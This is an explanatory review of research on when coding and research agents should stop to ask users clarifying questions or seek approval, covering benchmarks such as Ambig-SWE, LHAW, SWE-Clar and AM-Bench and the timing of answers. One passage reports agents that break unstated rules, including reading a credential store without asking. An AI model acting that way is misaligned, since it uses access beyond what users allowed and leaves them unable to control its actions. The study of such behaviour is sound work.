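# When long-running coding and research agents should pause to check with the user, and whether they can learn to

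## What a mid-task check-in is and why its timing matters

A mid-task check-in is a pause that an AI agent makes during a task to get an answer or an approval from its user. Check-ins are needed because people give agents long jobs with short instructions, and the agent eventually reaches a choice that the instructions don't settle. It can either stop and ask or guess and carry on. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents choose between asking and guessing, and to train them to choose better, mostly on coding tasks and less often on research tasks.

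### How a long-running agent works

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools, prompts and control flow. The scaffold runs a loop, which *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes in detail. The program sends the model the task description and a record of the work so far. The model requests a tool, such as one that reads a file, searches the code, edits a line or runs the tests. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the record and repeats the loop until the model returns a final response. The agent's trajectory is its full sequence of actions, usually tens to hundreds of them according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

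This loop doesn't involve the user unless its designers add a way to do so. That hardly matters for a five-minute job, since the user can look at the result and try again, but the jobs have grown. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at abilities that matter for AI research and development. METR expresses the size of the jobs an agent can manage as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the usual version as the task length, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent succeeds half the time. A time horizon therefore describes the size of the job, not how long the agent runs.

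### An export function with two things left out

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a function to its billing software that exports a customer's invoices to a file, but doesn't specify the file format or how to round amounts. The task is underspecified because the instructions leave out something the agent needs to complete it correctly. The format and the rounding rule are hidden requirements, meaning that the user has them in mind or the final tests check them, but the instructions don't state them.

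An agent could tell from the request alone that the format is missing and ask an up-front question, meaning one asked before it starts to explore or act.

However carefully the agent studied the request, it could not have known to ask about the rounding rule before starting. It discovers only by reading the code that the database stores amounts to a tenth of a cent, that the invoice page rounds every line, and that the monthly report adds up the lines and then rounds the total. For three lines of $10.004 each, the invoice page gives $30.00 and the report gives $30.01. Because the company's software uses both methods, the agent cannot learn from more reading which one the accountants expect.

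Later the agent finishes the function and the tests pass. The next step is to have the nightly transfer send the accountants the new export instead of the old one. The agent now has every fact it needs, but it doesn't have the user's consent.

Asking about the format or the rounding is a clarification question, a check-in that asks for information the agent lacks. Asking the user to look at the finished function before the switch is an approval request, which asks the user to accept a plan, an action or work done so far. Commercial software already makes this distinction. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle approvals and user input*, the company's model Claude turns to the user when it needs permission to use a tool or when it has clarifying questions, which it sends as multiple-choice options. In both cases Claude stops work until the user answers, and it can wait indefinitely.

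The two mechanisms differ in what triggers a pause, which matters for learning. A permission prompt appears when the model tries to use a tool that the developer's rules do not approve automatically, so the developer has set the conditions for pausing in advance. A clarifying question appears only if the model recognises that it is missing information. Most experiments study clarifying questions, probably because they are easier to score, since researchers can check whether the agent obtained the missing fact.

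An agent can mishandle a check-in by never asking, or by asking about the wrong thing, such as the name of the exported file, while it guesses the rounding rule. It may also ask the right question only after it has built everything on the wrong answer. Deciding whether to ask, choosing what to ask and timing the question are three different abilities, and it is easy to mistake a test of one for a test of another.

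### What asking costs, and what silence costs

A question in a chat disrupts little because the user is already waiting for the next message. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, finds more drawbacks in long tasks, where a question interrupts a person who has turned to other work, delays the task while the agent waits, and reduces trust if the agent asks too often. Check-ins also differ in what they require of a busy user. *Calm Agent* (2026), which considers users whose attention is mainly elsewhere, distinguishes a clarification from a request for a decision. For example, a user can answer a question about file format from memory ("CSV", a plain-text table format), but has to open the finished export and judge it before approving it.

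Models adjust how often they ask questions to how disruptive asking would be, at least when someone describes this to them. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, the same underspecified tasks with different notes about the user. One note described a supervisor sitting in a live session and waiting to answer. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 trials, the model asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress, 39.3% without any questions, rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor and by 16.7 with the executive. With the executive, the model therefore asked fewer than half as many questions but kept about two thirds of the improvement. The disruption was only described in the prompt, and nobody was actually kept from other work.

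Another problem with approval requests is that people stop reading them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% would like the agent to pause before it touches code that is critical, in production or important for security, and 57% would like a pause when the instructions are ambiguous. Yet 64% said that they often approve at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or using the internet, without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully review most of the code an agent writes. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but they make it doubtful that more approval requests would bring more scrutiny. However, developers who compared the changed lines of code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review, perhaps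 because they had something concrete to look at.

Failing to ask can also waste work. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have prevented the wasted work. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they had stepped in while an agent worked because it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, the most common reason reported. They could step in because they were watching. If nobody is watching, the wrong assumption ends up in the finished product, where it can look plausible and, like a one-cent difference in an invoice file, may go unnoticed for months.

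Some mistakes are also hard to undo. If the agent decides to tidy up the billing data by rounding the stored amounts to whole cents, the lost digits can't be recovered unless somebody kept a copy. The agent therefore has to check with the user before rounding.

### Step 2, step 10 and step 60

These downsides change over a trajectory, as an invented example shows. Suppose the export job takes 80 one-minute actions, and a question takes ten minutes of the user's attention and the agent's waiting time. The agent spends its first ten actions reading code, which it must do anyway. In four cases out of ten it finds the file format there, because an older export already uses it. In the other six the code doesn't help, and a guess has an even chance of being wrong. All the work from the eleventh action onward depends on the format.

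| When the agent asks | Chance that it still needs to ask | Cost if it asks | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2, before reading the code | it asks every time | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Step 10, after reading the code | 60% | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Step 60, after building on a guess | 60% | 10 minutes, plus an even chance of redoing 50 | 21 minutes |

At step 2, the agent interrupts the user for answers it could have found by itself. It asks no more often at step 60 than at step 10, but by step 60 each question means discarding an average of 25 minutes of work. The least wasteful time to ask is between these extremes, when the agent has read enough to know that the code won't answer its question but hasn't yet built anything on a guess.

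The rounding rule further weakens the case for asking early. At step 2 the agent does not know that two rules exist. It could ask whether there is anything else it should know, but then the user would have to find the gap, and they may have forgotten about the monthly report. On the other hand, a late answer about rounding might do little harm if the rule is in a single line that the agent can change in a minute. The harm from waiting grows faster when more of the intervening work depends on the missing fact.

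There is still a serious case for asking early, because users go home and a freelancer's client may not answer messages for days. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 test tasks built from paid software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. Because of such delays, it requires the agent to finish all its questions before it writes any code. *SWE-Clar* also examines when requirements emerged in real conversations between clients and freelancers. In conversations where the client added requirements after the first request, an average of 69.2% of those additions came in the first quarter of the exchange. That favours early questions, though roughly three in ten additions came later, and the paper notes that the timestamps do not show when coding began. The agents may also inspect the supplied files while they ask, so *SWE-Clar* tests something closer to step 10 than to step 2.

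### How researchers build the tests

To study this, experimenters need tasks with a known gap. They usually take a complete task that agents can already solve and remove some information, so that a new failure can be attributed to the missing information rather than a lack of skill. Pu and colleagues automated this. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and gives each piece two scores between 0 and 1, one for how much damage its removal would do and one for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal is the first score multiplied by one minus the second. Suppose the export task had originally specified both the format and the rounding rule. The format might score 1 for damage and 0.5 for guessability, giving a priority of 0.5. A rounding rule that nobody could guess would score 1 and 0, giving a priority of 1, so it would be the better piece to remove.

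The researchers then run agents on the shortened task several times. The gap is critical if the agents always fail. If they always succeed, they can evidently infer the missing piece. The researchers also discard cases where the removal has produced a different, valid task.

The missing piece goes to a simulated user, a language model that has the full requirements and answers in place of a person. The agent can send it questions during the task by calling a function, the ask tool. In Pu and colleagues' set-up, the simulated user answers only questions about the removed pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. A simulated user is more convenient than a real one because it is always available and never unsure of the requirements. It can still answer badly, so Li and colleagues have a second model check every reply before the agent sees it. The tasks can also be very short.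 In Gulati and colleagues' experiments, agents with complete instructions needed between 1 and 121 actions.

Many of these studies report pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds. Pu and colleagues took 100 tool-use tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve in three attempts with complete instructions, then removed information from them. The model's pass@3 fell to 47%, but recovered to 78% when it had a tool for asking questions.

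The measure gives credit for lucky guesses. If the export function has two possible formats and two possible rounding rules, an agent that picks at random gets both right one time in four. Over three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%, without asking the user anything. An agent that makes the same guess every time gains nothing from the extra attempts. Even with a single attempt, testing the finished file doesn't show whether the agent knew the rounding rule or guessed it.

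The main criticism of existing coding benchmarks in *HIL-BENCH* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is that an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked. One remedy is to leave out requirements that an agent can't guess. Li and colleagues instead test the agent's understanding separately. After the clarification phase, one copy of the agent writes the software while another answers questions about what the client wants. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models they tested, scored 87.5% on the questions but delivered fully working software in only 67% of the tasks, so a good part of its failures can't be explained by not knowing what the client wanted.

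Training may also discourage check-ins. If a developer rewards a model only for the finished result, guessing correctly gets the same reward as asking the user, and if the developer also penalizes extra steps, asking gets less.

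## Ambig-SWE: coding agents that rarely ask when an issue is vague

*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on software issues that lacked most of their details. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned that they could, as we would expect if training gives agents little reason to ask. The benchmark is now known as Ambig-SWE. All six models are now old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder from 2025, but experiments from October 2026 found much the same behavior in newer models.

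### One issue in two versions

The tasks come from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An issue is a bug report or change request posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each one comes with the project's code from that time and tests that a correct fix must pass. The makers of the set had already removed issues too vague to solve, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues treated the rest as complete.

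The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize every issue, asking for summaries that conveyed the general problem but were too abstract for a coding agent to solve. Some give very little detail. One describes a method failing on a certain kind of input that a similar method handles, but doesn't name the method. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original.

Every agent ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, under three settings. In the Full setting, it received the original issue. In the Hidden setting, it received the short version, with nobody to ask and no mention of asking. In the Interaction setting, it again received the short version, but a simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the missing details.

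Besides the original issue, this user had the developers' discussion of the problem, which agents in the Full setting also saw, and the paths of the files that needed changing, which those agents did not see. An agent that asked good questions could therefore learn something that agents in the Full setting did not have.

In the Interaction setting, the researchers required the agents to ask questions, because otherwise they asked none on most issues. The researchers told them in the prompt that the user had hidden some helpful details, made questions the first step, and allowed at most three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions anyway, so the researchers added a phase in which it could only ask questions. The Interaction results therefore measure how much the answers help an agent, not whether it would have asked for them on its own.

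### How much the answers recover

Claude Sonnet 4 resolved about 89% as many issues in the Interaction setting as in the Full setting. The same ratio was about 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-v2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. The two lowest ratios are based on few successes, since DeepSeek-v2 and Llama resolved only about 7% and 5% of the issues even with the user's help.

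The paper's headline improvement of up to 74% is Claude Haiku 3.5's relative gain in the Interaction setting over the Hidden one, where the agent has the short issue and can't ask about it. Haiku resolved 26.8% of the issues when it had the user's answers, which implies about 15% in the Hidden setting, a rise of about 11 percentage points. With the original issues, it resolved about a third.

The 80% and 89% figures overstate how much asking helped, because they include issues that an agent would have solved without asking. Haiku's Hidden and Full results are about 18 points apart, and it gained 11 of those points from the answers, or a little over 60% of the gap. The two calculations differ more when a model does well without answers, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that better programming models can reproduce the fault and get some of the missing details from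 the error output.

Qwen 3 Coder sometimes made up for missing details with general knowledge. On an issue about two-digit years, it recalled the relevant internet standards and correctly assumed that the code's cutoff year of 70 was wrong. Models' training data may also have included these public projects and their fixes. If so, the missing details were easier to guess than they would be in a company's private code.

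### Telling a vague issue from a complete one

A separate experiment tested whether agents ask questions when, and only when, they need to. Each agent received either the original issue or the short one, along with permission to ask. The experiment used three prompts. The neutral one invited questions if anything was unclear. The moderate one told the agent to check carefully that it had all the key information. The strong one told it that success depended on having every relevant detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

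Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, followed in brackets by the rates of needless and missed questions. A question is needless if the issue was complete, and missed if the agent received a short issue and didn't ask.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% (8%, 44%) | 74% (10%, 42%) | 89% (3%, 18%) |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) | 50% (0%, 100%) |
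| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% (0%, 81%) | 84% (24%, 9%) | 76% (36%, 10%) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% (0%, 97%) | 57% (2%, 90%) | 63% (6%, 66%) |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% (30%, 31%) | 57% (8%, 83%) | 51% (4%, 94%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (46%, 57%) | 47% (95%, 9%) | 52% (93%, 6%) |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to these results because opposite behaviors got similar scores. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt and scored 50%. Llama, when strongly encouraged to ask, did so on nearly every issue and scored 52%.

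Encouraging the models more strongly to ask questions didn't reliably help. The moderate prompt cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask a needed question from 81% to 9%, but raised its rate of needless questions from zero to 24%. DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement got stronger. Only Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with fewer errors of both kinds, and even at its best it didn't ask about 18% of the short issues.

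The test was also easier than real work, because the short issues look so different from the originals that an agent could tell many of them apart by length. Some natural issues have just as little detail, such as a request in the mathematics library SymPy for ASCII (plain-text) printing of singularity functions, with almost no further explanation. Others name the function and option involved and link to the discussion where the problem came up. A detailed issue like that can still omit an essential fact, as the billing request did with its rounding rule, and an agent couldn't detect the omission from the issue's length.

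About half the issues in the test were vague, and a different proportion would change how useful the agents' questions are. If only 10 tasks in 100 were vague, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with moderate encouragement would ask about 9 of those 10 and about 22 of the other 90, so roughly seven in ten of its interruptions would be needless. Claude Sonnet 4 with strong encouragement would ask about 8 of the 10 and about 3 of the 90, which most users could probably tolerate.

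### Reading the code before asking

The study's closest evidence on timing is the questions the models asked. According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of the answers were already in the code. For example, on an issue about a component of the astronomy library Astropy, DeepSeek-v2 asked the user what the component was for and how it currently worked. It could have learned at least how the component worked by opening the file.

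Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked an average of 3.80 questions and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, compared with 4.57 for DeepSeek-v2 and 6.02 for Qwen 3 Coder. To estimate how much information the agents gained, the researchers compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the short issue and of all the information the agent had after the exchange. A greater distance between the two embeddings indicates that the agent gained more information. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 and Qwen 3 Coder 0.179, so Sonnet 4 gained nearly as much information with a third fewer questions. The two models also resolved similar shares of the issues. The measure is crude because it doesn't account for how useful each detail was.

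An agent can ask few questions without having read the relevant material. Llama asked the fewest, 2.61 on average, but phrased them so generally that it learned little from the answers. Claude Haiku 3.5 used the same three-question template for every issue.

Requests for file paths fit the same pattern, because an agent can usually find the right file by searching. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got paths from the user on 9% of issues and DeepSeek-v2 on 31%. Without paths, DeepSeek-v2 wasted turns searching for the fault and resolved fewer than 5% of issues, worse than in the Hidden setting. With paths, it resolved 13%, although the issues on which it asked may have differed from the rest.

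These results give only limited support for exploring before asking. No model tried both orders, so the comparison also reflects differences in how strong the models are. The researchers had also made Qwen 3 Coder ask before doing anything else, which may explain much of its haste.

The detection test even put agents that explored first at a disadvantage, because it counted only questions asked in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues chose this limit because models that don't engage early rarely do so later. But an agent that read code for five turns and then asked the right question would count as having missed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4 may have asked about some of the short issues it apparently missed, but too late for the questions to count.

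The issues also gave agents no reason to wait before asking, because the details were missing from the start and an agent could have noticed this before opening a file. Ambig-SWE therefore can't show whether an agent would stop at step 40 to ask about a gap that only the work itself reveals. HiL-Bench deliberately includes gaps of that kind.

### Newer models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked whether agents asked questions at any point in a run. It tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families in four scaffolds, the programs around the models. Each of the 48 tasks had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. On those six, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the scaffolds and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Mainly because of NullClaw, the rate varied about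 twice as much between scaffolds as between models. Developers who want agents to ask more questions may therefore achieve more by changing the scaffold than by changing the model. However, runs were limited to five minutes, and nobody answered the questions.

The agents rarely asked about constraints, the rules on what they may do or touch, probably because they could keep working without them. When Huang and colleagues left out the goal, agents completed 13.8% of tasks. When they left out the constraints, agents completed 77.5%, slightly more than with full instructions, but every completed run broke a rule. Nobody had told the agents these rules, but the violations in one task include reading a store of credentials, and a careful contractor would ask before doing that. Asking in such a case is closer to requesting approval than to clarifying the task, and an agent that pauses only when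 stuck will never do it.

Newer models also stop asking too soon even when told to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, the benchmark of freelance software jobs, Li and colleagues told agents to question the client and set no limit on the number of questions. When the agents ended the conversation, the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The answers closed 62% of the gap between having no client to ask and having the complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Claude Haiku 3.5 closed a similar share on Ambig-SWE, where the jobs are much smaller.

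Small, self-contained problems are easier for agents to ask about. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed information from short programming exercises and found that OpenAI's GPT-5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing technical conditions, usually within one or two exchanges. Deciding whether to ask is harder. *CONTRA* (2026), which includes agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its own method first searches broadly for possible questions, then filters them.

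Few of these experiments deal with timing. The exchanges in *ClarEval* all come before the agent writes code, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) deliberately studies a single round of questions. *SWE-Clar* directly compares its usual rule, that all questions come before any code, with a version that lets the agent alternate between asking and coding. Luna delivered fully working software in 49% of tasks when it asked first and in 26% when it could ask throughout. Flash dropped from 39% to 13%. Both models also gave less accurate answers afterwards about what the client wanted.

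Luna solved 30 tasks only when it asked before coding and seven only when it could keep asking while it coded. For Flash, the counts were 29 and three. The *SWE-Clar* paper suggests that agents that ask while coding confuse assumptions they have dropped with what the client has confirmed. A phase reserved for questions may instead help simply because agents ask more. Separating the effect of a late answer from the effect of too few questions would require an experiment that keeps the answer the same and varies only when the agent receives it.

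## Supplying the missing information at different points of a task

In May 2026, Gulati and colleagues published an experiment in which they gave agents incomplete tasks, supplied the missing fact at one of five points in the work, and compared how often the agents succeeded. The tasks came from LHAW, the collection that Pu and colleagues made by removing information from complete tasks. On short tool-use tasks, agents that weren't given their goal needed it almost immediately. On coding tasks, even a very late answer was better than none.

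### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 office tasks and found four kinds of information whose absence caused trouble.

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary." (Of what, and for whom?) |
| Constraint | The rules, thresholds or methods to follow | "List top customers." (By revenue or by number of orders?) |
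| Input | Which file, database or system to use | "Use the latest dataset." (Which one, and where is it?) |
| Context | Background knowledge, jargon or unstated conventions | "Send the report to the team." (Which team?) |

In the invoice example, the file format is part of the goal and the rounding rule is a constraint.

A program can delete such a detail or make it vague. One of the office tasks asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact color code. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", while the version with the detail deleted asks the agent to change the color. In a trial on 233 shortened tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 29.6% when details were deleted and 19.2% when they were made vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents confidently guess wrong when given a phrase like "the file", but notice more easily when the detail is missing altogether.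 The final collection uses only deletion, so its gaps may be easier to notice than those in everyday requests.

The researchers then labeled each shortened task by how repeated attempts ended. Of the 285 tasks, 121 are outcome-critical, meaning every attempt fails; 94 are divergent, meaning at least one attempt succeeds but the attempts pass different checkpoints; and 70 are benign, meaning the agent reliably succeeds. The tasks come from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code.

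How much asking helps depends heavily on this classification. On the outcome-critical tasks from MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5's pass@3 rose from 14% to 70% when it could ask the simulated user. On the benign tasks, its pass@3 rose from 90% to 100%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 95% to 85%.

### Counting what each question gains

Pu and colleagues also measured how efficiently models ask questions, dividing the improvement in success by the total number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 percentage points of pass@3 from asking. Sonnet asked 186 questions and gained 0.17 points per question, while GPT-5.2 asked about 480 and gained 0.07 per question.

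A model can score high on this measure while missing many chances to ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result of any model on any benchmark, 0.24 points per question on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of its attempts and gained less than five points overall. The measure also ignores timing, so a question that prevents 30 wasted actions counts the same as one that forces the agent to redo them, as long as the agent eventually succeeds.

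The study's only evidence on timing comes from using a language model to check for mistakes in the attempts where agents asked questions. This check found timing errors in 0% to 4% of these attempts, depending on the agent's model, fewer than any other type of mistake. It found questions about the wrong thing in 35% to 47% and badly worded questions in 45% to 97%, mostly because agents packed several questions into one.

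The errors were so rare that this analysis is weak evidence of a timing problem, though Gulati and colleagues cite it as such. The low figures also don't show that agents time their questions well. The judge could flag an agent for asking everything up front only if it had asked at least three questions, and most models averaged between one and two. If an agent began critical work before asking a necessary question, the judge counted this as asking too little, a category that covered 21% to 31% of the attempts. Nobody tested whether the same question would have helped more at another time.

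### The same answer at five points

Gulati and colleagues ran that test on 84 of the shortened tasks: 36 from MCP-Atlas, 30 from TheAgentCompany and 18 from SWE-Bench Pro. They used four models that are now old: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2.

For each model and task, the researchers first ran the agent three times with complete instructions and used the average number of actions as the task's expected length. They then started the agent with one fact missing from the instructions and supplied it in a user message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected length. If the expected length was 40 actions, the message arrived after action 4, 12, 20, 28 or 36. A typical message read, "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent had no tool for asking the user questions, so it couldn't get the fact any earlier.

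For comparison, the agents also did each task with complete instructions and with the shortened instructions alone. With three attempts in each of the seven conditions, the experiment had 6,048 runs.

The table gives pass@3 for the two kinds of information that showed a timing pattern on MCP-Atlas, and for all four kinds on SWE-Bench Pro. The number in brackets is how many task-model pairs each row covers.

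| Missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas: input (28) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
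| SWE-Bench Pro: input (24) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: context (12) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The pattern is clearest in the first row, where an agent that learned its goal 10% of the way through the task did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Learning the goal at the 30% point gave only a quarter of the benefit, and learning it at the 70% point gave none.

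In one MCP-Atlas task, for example, the user wants data exported in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the models choose JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. An agent told at the 10% point that the user wants CSV produces it from the start. At the 50% point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to throw away three to five actions. At the 90% point, all three had finished the job in the wrong format.

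Information about missing inputs loses value more slowly, probably because agents can look for the inputs themselves. In another task, the user mentions "the customer database" but not the table that holds the customers. The agents eventually found the right table by listing the tables and examining their columns. This kind of search takes effort, however. In *AM-Bench*, which tested newer models, Huang and colleagues found that agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens per run when the context was unclear, a category that includes missing data sources. The extra effort didn't raise their success rate.

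### How much work depends on the answer

Gulati and colleagues explain these patterns with an inequality:

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

VOI_d(t), the value of information, is how much the agent's chance of success rises if it learns a missing fact of kind d at time t. VOI_d(0) is the rise if it knows the fact from the start. C_d(t), the commitment, is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing fact. Learning the fact can still have its full value if none of those actions depend on it, but has no value if all of them do, because the inequality assumes that the agent can't undo its actions.

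The researchers expected the agent to become committed at different speeds, depending on what information was missing. A goal affects nearly every later action, so the agent commits quickly. An input affects only the steps that use the data. The agent may not notice a constraint until it has broken it, so it may have to make repairs if the answer comes late.

On MCP-Atlas, for example, knowing the goal from the start raises pass@3 from 0.40 to 0.80, so VOI(0) is 0.40. At the 10% point, the gain is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. The inequality then requires 0.38 ≤ 0.40 × (1 − C), so C is at most 0.05. The gain falls to 0.10 at the 30% point, where C is at most 0.75, and to 0.04 at the 50% point, where C is at most 0.90. From the 70% point on, there is no gain, so the inequality holds for any value of C.

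These limits are weak evidence of how committed the agents were. At the 30% point, C might have been 0.2, and the answer might have lost value for another reason, such as the agent ignoring it. To test the explanation, researchers would have to count the actions that depended on the missing fact and compare the result with the lost value.

They did measure something similar, which they call wasted compute, the share of the agent's actions before the answer that don't appear in the run with complete instructions. The agent may still have learned something from some of these actions, so the figures are upper limits on the waste.

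| Benchmark | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (share of actions) | 38.4% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| TheAgentCompany (share of actions) | 0.0% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 17.6% | 21.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (number of actions) | 0.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

Wasted work grows faster than the percentages do, because each percentage applies to a larger number of actions. On an office task expected to take 40 actions, about three of the first 20 are wasted (13.7%), compared with about eight of the first 36 (21.7%).

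The MCP-Atlas figures also cast doubt on the inequality's main assumption. At the 10% point, 38.4% of the agents' actions were potentially wasted. If the agents had been unable to recover from these actions, an answer could have kept at most about 62% of its value, but answers about the goal kept 95%. The comparison is rough because the waste figure covers all four kinds of information, but it suggests that agents can often recover from a wrong start.

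This is especially true of code. In the invoice example, 50 of the agent's first 60 actions depend on the file format, so C is 0.83 and the inequality predicts that the answer keeps at most 17% of its value. But the agent can rewrite the export function, so the late answer delays the user by another 50 minutes and the final product can be just as good. The inequality is much more accurate for actions such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

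### Is a late answer worse than none?

In Gulati and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned the goal at the 90% point had a pass@3 of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for agents that never learned it. Late answers about constraints, inputs and context also beat no answer at both the 70% and the 90% point. These coding results contradict the claim in their abstract that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking.

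The three benchmarks give 11 combinations of benchmark and kind of information. When agents received the answer at the 90% point, they did better than without an answer in six combinations, equally well in three and worse in two. The two worse results were for goals and inputs on MCP-Atlas. For goals, the difference was negligible, with a success rate of 0.39 with the answer and 0.40 without it. For inputs, the rates were 0.25 with the answer (7 successes in 28 pairs) and 0.33 without it (about 10 in 30).

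Most of the other differences are just as fragile. The drop for goals on MCP-Atlas, from 0.78 to 0.50, means 9 of 18 pairs succeeded instead of 14. Since up to four models worked on each task, those 18 pairs could come from as few as five tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents did better without the missing context than with complete instructions, which can only be noise or a quirk of the set-up. The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. SWE-Bench Pro had 18 tasks and three models, or 54 pairs, but its four rows cover 88. Perhaps the researchers counted tasks with two missing facts twice.

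They also looked for the latest point at which an answer still made a statistically significant difference, and found one only for goals and constraints on outcome-critical tasks, at 30% of the expected length. Answers about inputs made no statistically significant difference at any point, even at 10%, so the abstract's claim that they keep their value until about halfway has weak support. On MCP-Atlas, the evidence for it is a pass@3 of 0.36 with the answer given at the 50% point, compared with 0.33 with no answer.

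The same percentage also represents different numbers of actions on different tasks. MCP-Atlas tasks have an expected length of 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. On a six-action task, the 10% and 30% points both come after the first action, because the researchers rounded down. On a 121-action coding task, the 10% point comes after action 12, by which time the agent may have read a good deal of code. Settling the goal in the first 10% therefore requires asking almost immediately on MCP-Atlas but leaves time to explore on a long coding task. Some coding tasks had an expected length of one action, so all five answers arrived at the same point, which makes late answers on SWE-Bench Pro look somewhat better than they were.

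The results from TheAgentCompany and from the constraint tasks on MCP-Atlas are of little use for judging timing. On TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions. Their pass@3 was 0.20 on the tasks used to test missing goals, 0.29 on those for missing inputs and zero on those for missing constraints. On the MCP-Atlas constraint tasks, agents scored 0.12 both with complete instructions and with no answer, so the missing constraint can't explain the low score. That score is surprising, because Pu and colleagues had chosen MCP-Atlas tasks that their reference models could solve. Some of the messages to the agents were also hard to understand. One read, "I'm looking at last month of 2022. Also, 0.50."

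Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing patterns belong to the tasks and not to particular models, because different models' results on TheAgentCompany correlate, with a Kendall's τ (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect) of 0.78 to 0.87. But they correlated the models' success on each task, not the effect of timing. Models that fail the same hard tasks would agree closely even if timing made no difference.

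### Late messages in other experiments

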